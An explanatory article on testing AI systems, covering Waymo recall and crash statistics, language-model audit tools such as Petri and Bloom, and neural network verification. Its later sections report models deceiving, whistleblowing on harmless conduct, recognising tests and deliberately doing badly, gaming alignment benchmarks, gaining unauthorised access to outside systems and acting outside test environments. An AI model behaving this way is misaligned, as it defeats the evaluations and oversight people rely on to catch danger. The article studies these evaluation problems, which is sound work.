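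The totals combine every version of the software since driverless rides began. Under Littlewood's strict rule, the record of old versions should not count towards the current one. But a fleet this large gathers new evidence quickly. The published figures imply that the cars drove about 50 million miles from April to June without a serious crash, since the total was three at the end of both March and June. Human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes over that distance. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of it having none would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

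### What can Waymo now claim about deaths?

The simplest bound on the death rate requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, passed that distance in early July 2026, but by then at least two people had died in crashes that involved one of its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

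Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Its most serious category, which includes any fatal crashes, contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. That total would not include a fatal crash on a freeway or one still waiting for a police report.

The table shows what Waymo could claim with 95% confidence for each possible count. It uses the human rate given earlier, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and assumes that no more fatal crashes happen and the fleet keeps driving 4 million miles a week.

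| Fatal crashes | Upper limit on the rate after 271.3 million miles | Miles needed to claim a rate no higher than the human one | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 per 100 million | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million | April 2027 |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million | December 2027 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million | August 2028 |

With two fatal crashes, the observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles. That is lower than the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the deaths alone don't show whether the cars are safer.

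The comparison is also rough because the human figure counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while the table counts fatal crashes involving a Waymo. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, but a rate based on vehicles would count both cars. A vehicle-based benchmark would be fairer to Waymo and would probably shorten the wait.

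Indirect evidence suggests that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They don't drink, look at phones or deliberately speed, and these habits contribute to many fatal crashes. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But all of these crashes involved human drivers, so they could not include fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

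### Flooded roads

Mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone don't show up in the crash record. Most of Waymo's 2026 recalls were for such mistakes. In a recall, Waymo changes the cars' software or where they may drive, which it can do itself because it owns all the cars.

On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather and reports no injuries.

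The same day, Waymo restricted driving at places and times where faster roads were likely to flood. Four days later, its internal Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary remedy, Waymo set weather limits and changed the cars' maps. NHTSA replied that Waymo must file an amended report once it could describe a permanent remedy.

The sensors worked in this case, but the system made the wrong decision about what to do next. That decision requires an estimate of the water's depth and a rule for what depth is too deep.

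### Closed lanes in spring

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a sign closing a ramp in Phoenix and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo limited freeway driving while it improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active roadworks.

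In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that in the Bay Area events its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A car that gave too much priority to other hazards may still have detected the cones. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that none of the 13 events caused a collision or an injury.

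The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

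### Closed lanes again in autumn

The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars were in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, according to the recall notice, the company issued an update to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes coned off for construction. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports an incident with three cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

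The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back while somebody clears the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before encountering one, but still slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

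California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November. Rivers notes that these events also caused no collisions or injuries.

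The other recall concerned police hand signals and followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

An older remedy raises a similar question. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

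In the flood, school-bus and hand-signal cases, the car first responded reasonably, by slowing for the water, stopping for the bus or obeying the officer, but made a mistake some seconds later. Replayed recordings would probably miss such a mistake. Closed-loop simulation could catch it if each run continued long enough and the test oracle kept checking after the first response.

### Should testing have caught these failures?

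TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out that roadworks are a daily feature of American freeways, and concludes that a service that could not handle them was not ready to drive there. This criticism is stronger because the problem returned in October, after Waymo had studied 13 examples, written a remedy and put the cars back on the freeway.

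The strong crash record is only a partial answer, because it covers surface streets and the construction failures happened on freeways. A system can be much safer than people on one kind of road and unready for another. The freeway failures may also have been dangerous even though none led to a collision. A car driving at speed through a closed lane could hit a worker on foot, and by the 3/p bound, 24 reported events without an injury are still consistent with an injury rate as high as one in eight.

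Outsiders also cannot turn the 24 events into a rate per mile, because Waymo does not give its freeway mileage in these filings. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but usually nobody records it unless they hit something, so there is no human benchmark for comparison.

The events were correlated. Seven cars made the mistake on one day in May and three on one day in November, probably because cars with the same software respond similarly to the same arrangement of cones. Car after car can therefore enter the same closed lane, whereas if one human driver misreads a closure, the next may well get it right. A tester who counts each car as a separate trial will think the fleet's estimated failure rate is more precise than it is.

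#### Were these scenes in the simulator?

The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both Waymo's May and June reports, and neither describes the tests the software had passed. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on why world models have trouble with roadworks, assumes that the training system included floods and construction zones. It attributes the trouble to familiar elements combining on the road in new ways, with different speeds, traffic and temporary signs. That is plausible, but the column offers no evidence about Waymo's simulator.

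The simulator could depict a flood, since Waymo's February announcement of its world model included a flooded cul-de-sac. That does not show that anybody tested the software on a flooded 40 mph road. If nobody did, the list of scenarios was incomplete. If somebody did and the simulated car stopped, the simulator got something important wrong. If the simulated car slowed and drove on, as the real one did, the oracle may have scored the run as a pass because there was no collision. Simulating more miles would not fix any of these faults, and each needs a different repair.

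### Deployment as a form of testing

Running a fleet in service is a test that avoids two of the main weaknesses of simulation, because the cars meet situations as often as they really occur and there is no sim-to-real gap. It tests the maps, the weather rules and the remote staff as well as the driving software. Its great disadvantage is that passengers and other road users bear the risk during the test.

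Testing driverless cars on public roads is defensible because a developer can use one failure to correct its whole fleet, faster than any licensing authority could teach thousands of human drivers. After a failure on one flooded road, Waymo restricted its whole fleet within the day. It installed the June update on all its driverless cars in two weeks.

Developers can also turn one logged failure into many tests. DoNews describes how they might use one drive into a construction zone to build a set of simulated scenes with different speeds, cone positions, temporary closures and behaviour from nearby cars. A fix has to work in all of them, because software that passes only the original scene may have learned little beyond it. The column cites World Engine, a system from a University of Hong Kong team with Huawei and Tsinghua University, which finds dangerous moments in driving logs, turns them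 into interactive scenes and generates variations for testing and further training.

Developers also have to check that fixing one problem has not caused another. The same column reports research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues in Michigan on a "seesaw effect", in which safety training improves a driving model in some scenes and makes it worse in others. A car that brakes for every stray cone will stay out of roadworks, but the driver behind may run into it. Simulation is well suited to this check because developers can rerun the whole library of old scenes after each change.

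The return of the closed-lane failures shows how hard it is to establish that a remedy works. From 19 May until 25 June, Waymo restricted the freeway driving that would have tested its remedy most directly. Until the cars returned, its evidence must have come largely from simulation, test tracks, cars with safety drivers or whatever freeway driving the restrictions still allowed. Suppose a car enters a closed lane once in 100,000 freeway miles, and a developer believes an update has made this ten times rarer. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 million freeway miles without an incident, which the cars can drive only once they are back on the freeway.

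## Can language models and AI agents be tested this way?

A chatbot's input is mostly text, so a tester can send it exactly the kind of message a user would, whereas a driving simulator has to imitate cameras, tyres and pedestrians and gets some of them wrong. But chatbot users ask about almost anything, so nobody can write down the operational profile. The answers are also free text, so a program checking them has no clear event, like a collision, to detect.

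Language models also get far more use than any fleet of cars. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a model that fails once in a million queries fails 1,000 times a day.

Developers now test on a larger scale by using other language models to write the prompts, play the user, imitate software tools and grade the results. This removes most of the human labour, but each part of the test then depends on a model that makes its own mistakes.

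### Models that write the tests

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a trained classifier flagged tens of thousands of offensive replies. As with fuzzing, the count was not a failure rate, because the test used questions the first model tended to write rather than those users ask.

Testing an agent takes a series of steps rather than single questions, because what the agent sees next depends on what it has just done. Newer tools therefore use a model as a closed-loop simulator. If the agent asks to open a file, the simulating model makes up the file's contents. This lets a tester set up a fictional company in minutes, without building any of its software. As in video world models, nothing keeps the invented world consistent, so a file may have different contents the second time the agent opens it.

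### An audit with Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Petri, a free tool of this kind. Petri uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor runs the scenario, and the judge scores the result.

A researcher starts with a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target will hide a mistake from its employer. The auditor invents a setting, writes to the target as a user would, and makes up a result whenever the target calls a tool. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge then reads the full transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception, flattery or helping with a harmful request. Researchers can read the transcripts with the worst scores first.

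Petri's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 leading models. It found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Some models tried to report their fictional employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They may have been following a familiar story pattern without checking whether anyone would be hurt.

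Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported that a third version came out in May, when Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to test whether models will sabotage AI research.

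Petri is good at finding behaviour that nobody was looking for, but poor at measuring how often that behaviour occurs. The auditor steers each run towards problematic behaviour and usually improvises a different setting, so two runs from the same instruction are usually different tests. This makes it hard to change one detail and rerun the same scene, which Yin and colleagues were able to do with their simulated drivers.

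A companion tool, Bloom, does measure frequency. The researcher names a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios and reports how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives results for four behaviours on 16 models. The scores reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. They are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but they are based on scenarios that a model wrote. A model that misbehaves in 5% of Bloom's scenarios may do so far less often, or more often, with real users.

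### A thousand false alarms

When failures are rare, even a small grader error rate can badly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a million runs contain ten real failures. The grader catches all ten but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good runs, which is about 1,000 runs. Only about one flag in a hundred then marks a real failure, and a tester who counts flags will report a failure rate about 100 times too high.

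Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much. Even if the tester knows that the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, the number of false alarms will typically vary by about 32 from one set of a million runs to the next, which is enough to hide the ten real failures. The tester also won't know the rate exactly, and to measure it to within 1% of its value, people would have to check about 10 million good runs by hand to find about 10,000 false alarms.

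Having people read the flagged transcripts takes much less work. At five minutes each, 1,010 transcripts would take one person about two weeks. A second grading model could first reduce the number they need to read. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, both would wrongly flag only about one transcript. But two language models may well make mistakes on the same transcripts, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same inputs.

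Reading only the flagged transcripts does not reveal failures that the grader missed. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can use the 3/p bound to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts is a failure. A million runs could still contain nearly 1,000 missed failures. A better check is to plant known failures among the transcripts. A grader that catches all of 300 planted failures probably misses fewer than 1% of failures like those. The result may not hold for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

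Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, for security tests in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic found three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan had left out some transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and nothing else as serious.

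The larger scan found all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty.

### Right once and right every time

A single score can also hide how a model's errors are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

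If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The family's score is the product of this fraction over its four questions. It estimates the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right when it meets each question four times. With six right answers out of six, the fraction is 1. With five, it is 5/15, so one mistake in a family's 24 answers reduces the family's score from 100% to 33%.

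| Model | Right on one try | Same question right four times | All four variants right four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five most reliable models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Their scores fall slightly when a question is repeated and much more when it is varied. GPT-6.2 Astra's score falls 0.3 percentage points from the first column to the second and another 5.1 from the second to the third.

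If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. The true figure is higher because a model tends to get a given question always right or always wrong. A thousand runs of one prompt are therefore much weaker evidence than single runs of a thousand different prompts.

Models from different companies also share weak spots. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. A majority vote among the models would probably have got that variant wrong.

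Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for easy questions in general. They also don't show that models are less reliable than people. Human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, and they mostly made mistakes on different kinds of questions than the models did. People did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while about 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image.

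The exam's oracle also needed a lot of work. After removing questions that people found hard, the researchers dropped 115 of the remaining 251 families for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task. A language model graded the answers. A second model checked only the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly acceptable, so this check could not find bad answers that the grader had passed.

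### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by running the query many times. The probability of one exact answer can be calculated in a single pass, from the probabilities the model gives each word. Even if no query in a test produces a dangerous answer, the tester can use these probabilities to see which came closest, which Uesato and colleagues could not do with their robots.

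The forecast comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−g),

and they find c and g by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, while n grew tenfold. If the pattern holds, −log Q falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, to 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the dangerous answer about one time in 60, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably never have produced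 that answer.

Risk can also add up across many queries even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

To check their forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

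A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether a model needs more work. It is much weaker as proof of safety because it relies on extrapolation, as Butler and Finelli's fitted line did. Jones and colleagues tested their line over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six. They suggest that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph, which is true, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight over all six.

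The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Some failures may also give no warning. If a model misbehaves only when a message contains a specific phrase, its answers to every other query may look safe.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a car's pedestrian detector, a language model might behave better because it is being tested. Its training data includes a great deal about AI tests, and it may detect that the company files in a test look invented. The resulting difference between behaviour in tests and in real use is a form of the sim-to-real gap. Running more tests does not reduce this gap, because the model can recognise all of them as tests.

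In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. When one test and one piece of real use were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same year, about 13% of transcripts included a remark by the model that it might be in a test. The model could have recognised more of the tests than that, because it can recognise one without mentioning it.

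How much this matters depends on the share of tests that the model recognises. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate r in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share w of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − w) × r.

If w, the share of tests the agent recognises, is 13%, the test understates the problem by 13%, which hardly matters, but if w is 99.9%, it understates the problem by a factor of a thousand. A tester who knew w could correct for it, as long as the unrecognised tests were typical of the rest. But the unrecognised tests may be the ones with the least at stake, because a scenario that gives an agent an easy chance to do something terrible is also the most likely to look like a test.

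The uncertainty already affects how developers and evaluators interpret their results. AISI and Anthropic agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in AISI's tests and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict the same test results, but they predict different behaviour in use.

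#### Making tests look real

Developers respond by making the test look more like ordinary work. An add-on to Petri called Dish runs the target inside software that people use, such as the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Meridian Labs, which built Dish with AISI's red team, says the target gets the real instructions and tool descriptions, so the auditor has less to invent. Dish's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, also lists an optional filter that scores the auditor's messages and the tool results for realism and rejects those that score too low.

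The auditor still makes up the user and the tool results, so a careful model may notice inconsistencies in them. Connecting the agent to real tools would remove these inconsistencies but could cause real harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents acted outside their test environment during an evaluation (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*).

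A realism filter, itself a language model, can also miss clues, and a target more capable than the filter may detect them. Comparing test transcripts with records of real use would be a stronger check, similar to running the same case in a simulator and on a track. However, records of real use contain few of the high-stakes situations that the tests are for.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

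Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Alignment tests are only one part of the argument, which also relies on claims about what the models can do and how well the company monitors them. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Its overall rating of the risk from misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

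In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

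The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions before publication.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound, but it has to be made again for each more capable model. It also relies on the model failing tests of dangerous tasks. Completing such a task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

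Alignment tests can also be less reliable if developers use similar tests in training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. Developers can withhold some scenarios from everyone who trains the model, as researchers do with ordinary test data. But a model trained on thousands of similar scenarios may have learned what they have in common, and could use that to game the hidden ones too.

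## Can mathematical proof cover what testing leaves out?

A model can't game a proof by recognising it as a test, because a proof covers every input in a stated set. A proof also settles what a failed search for adversarial examples leaves open, namely whether such inputs exist. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the question that formal verification asks of a neural network as

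for every x in X, f(x) is not in S,

where X is the set of inputs, f is the network and S is the set of unsafe outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. It may return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X that produces an unsafe output), or no answer before its time runs out.

### Passing bounds through a small network

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Suppose that a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

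a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

An engineer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the size of x and so never exceeds 1. But nobody can find such a bound by inspection in a network with thousands of units, so a verifier needs a mechanical method.

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity, layer by layer. Here a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That isn't enough for a proof, because 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is loose because the method ignores that a and b depend on the same x and can't both be 1.

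Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x is positive or zero, then a = x and b = 0, so y is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again at most 1. Each case specifies which units are on and which are off, leaving only linear arithmetic, which standard methods solve exactly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

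A better bound can avoid some of the splitting. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any cases. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, and the final bound may again be too loose. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds with straight lines, split the problem in two if the bounds are too loose, and repeat this for each half. In the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially.

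### Proofs about collision avoidance

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied exact verification to ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its decision table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so engineers had trained 45 small networks to imitate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give a wrong instruction between the tested points.

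Reluplex avoids most of the splitting by letting a trial solution temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the broken units one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two required that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft was directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, one in 7.8 hours and the other in 3.5. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a counterexample to one of the ten properties after 11 hours, an input for which the network disagreed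 with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

A verifier can show that a network breaks a rule, but people have to decide whether the rule is right. For example, one property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring choice when the other aircraft was far away, and 35 of the 36 networks checked broke it. The networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, which can be a turn even when the danger has passed. This behavior was later judged acceptable, so the property was a poor requirement.

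The proofs also cover only the network's instructions, not whether an aircraft that follows them will avoid a collision. That depends on how the aircraft and its neighbour move, so engineers still need to simulate encounters. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim its results were fully rigorous.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the 13 verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, including those Reluplex had failed to settle, in at most 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

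The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the problems.

| Network | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
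| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was among the easiest because difficulty depends more on how many units can switch on or off as the input varies within the allowed set than on the total number of units. Some of the VGG16 cases allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most units fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use more complicated operations than ReLU, and their designers had removed the cases that a simple method could prove.

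α,β-CROWN calculates its bounds on a GPU, so cheap parallel computing has helped proof as well as testing. But if every split doubles the work, a thousand times as much computing pays for only about ten more levels of splitting. When the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image cases for six networks trained to be easy to verify, it failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. Those failures alone used 35 days of computing time.

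#### Wrong proofs

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, sometimes because a counterexample was missing or invalid. Even α,β-CROWN had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers used an AI coding agent to write it in two months.

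The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. Some false proofs may go unnoticed. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may be right, but any mistake was unlikely to be exposed, because the designers of these cases had removed the images for which they could easily find adversarial examples. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

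Researchers test verifiers on networks for which the correct answer is known or in which counterexamples have been deliberately hidden. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, and engineers would no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

### How far behind is verification?

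The National Academies wrote in 2025 that verification methods were "orders of magnitude behind current state-of-the-art perception models". They based this on the 2023 competition, whose leading method worked mainly on small images. They also judged that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's chatbots.

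The 2026 results mostly support this judgement. The largest network in the competition is still VGG16, which has been included since 2022. Some driving models now have 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGG16. That is also more than 2,000 times as many as the CIFAR-100 classifiers have, and a fifth of the cases on those classifiers remain unsettled.

Researchers have made more progress on size by designing networks that are easy to certify. Suppose that the sign of a score f(x) decides between two labels, and that the score can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input. No change smaller than

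|f(x)| / K

can then alter the label. An upper limit on K for the whole network is the product of the limits for its layers. This is useless for most ordinary networks, since 50 layers with a limit of 2 each give about 10¹⁵. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built every layer from operations with a limit of 1, such as rotations and shifts, so that the product is also 1. One ordinary run of the network then gives a guarantee for an image, with no splitting.

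The largest of these networks has 2 billion parameters. It labels 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and for 41.2% the label is both correct and guaranteed to stay the same under any change of total size up to 36/255, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical picture, a change of that size alters each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. A version trained for changes of total size 1, still under one step per value, gives correct and guaranteed labels for only 22.4% of photographs. Proofs can therefore cover large networks, but only for tiny changes, and these networks are much less accurate than the best ordinary ones.

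A certificate for a language model can depend partly on testing. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for certifying that GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, will predict the same next word when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples, but attacks broke some of the certificates. Raising a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 removed the known failures and reduced the certified share to 40%. Choosing a margin because attacks no longer succeed is a form of testing, so a later attack could still break one of the remaining certificates.

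After verifying a component, engineers also need to evaluate the system around it. The National Academies found little literature or established practice on evaluating learned components once they are part of a larger system in service, and called this kind of evaluation "largely a green field". The UN driving rules and the ISO simulator scheme of 2026 fill only part of this gap.

### Properties that nobody can write down

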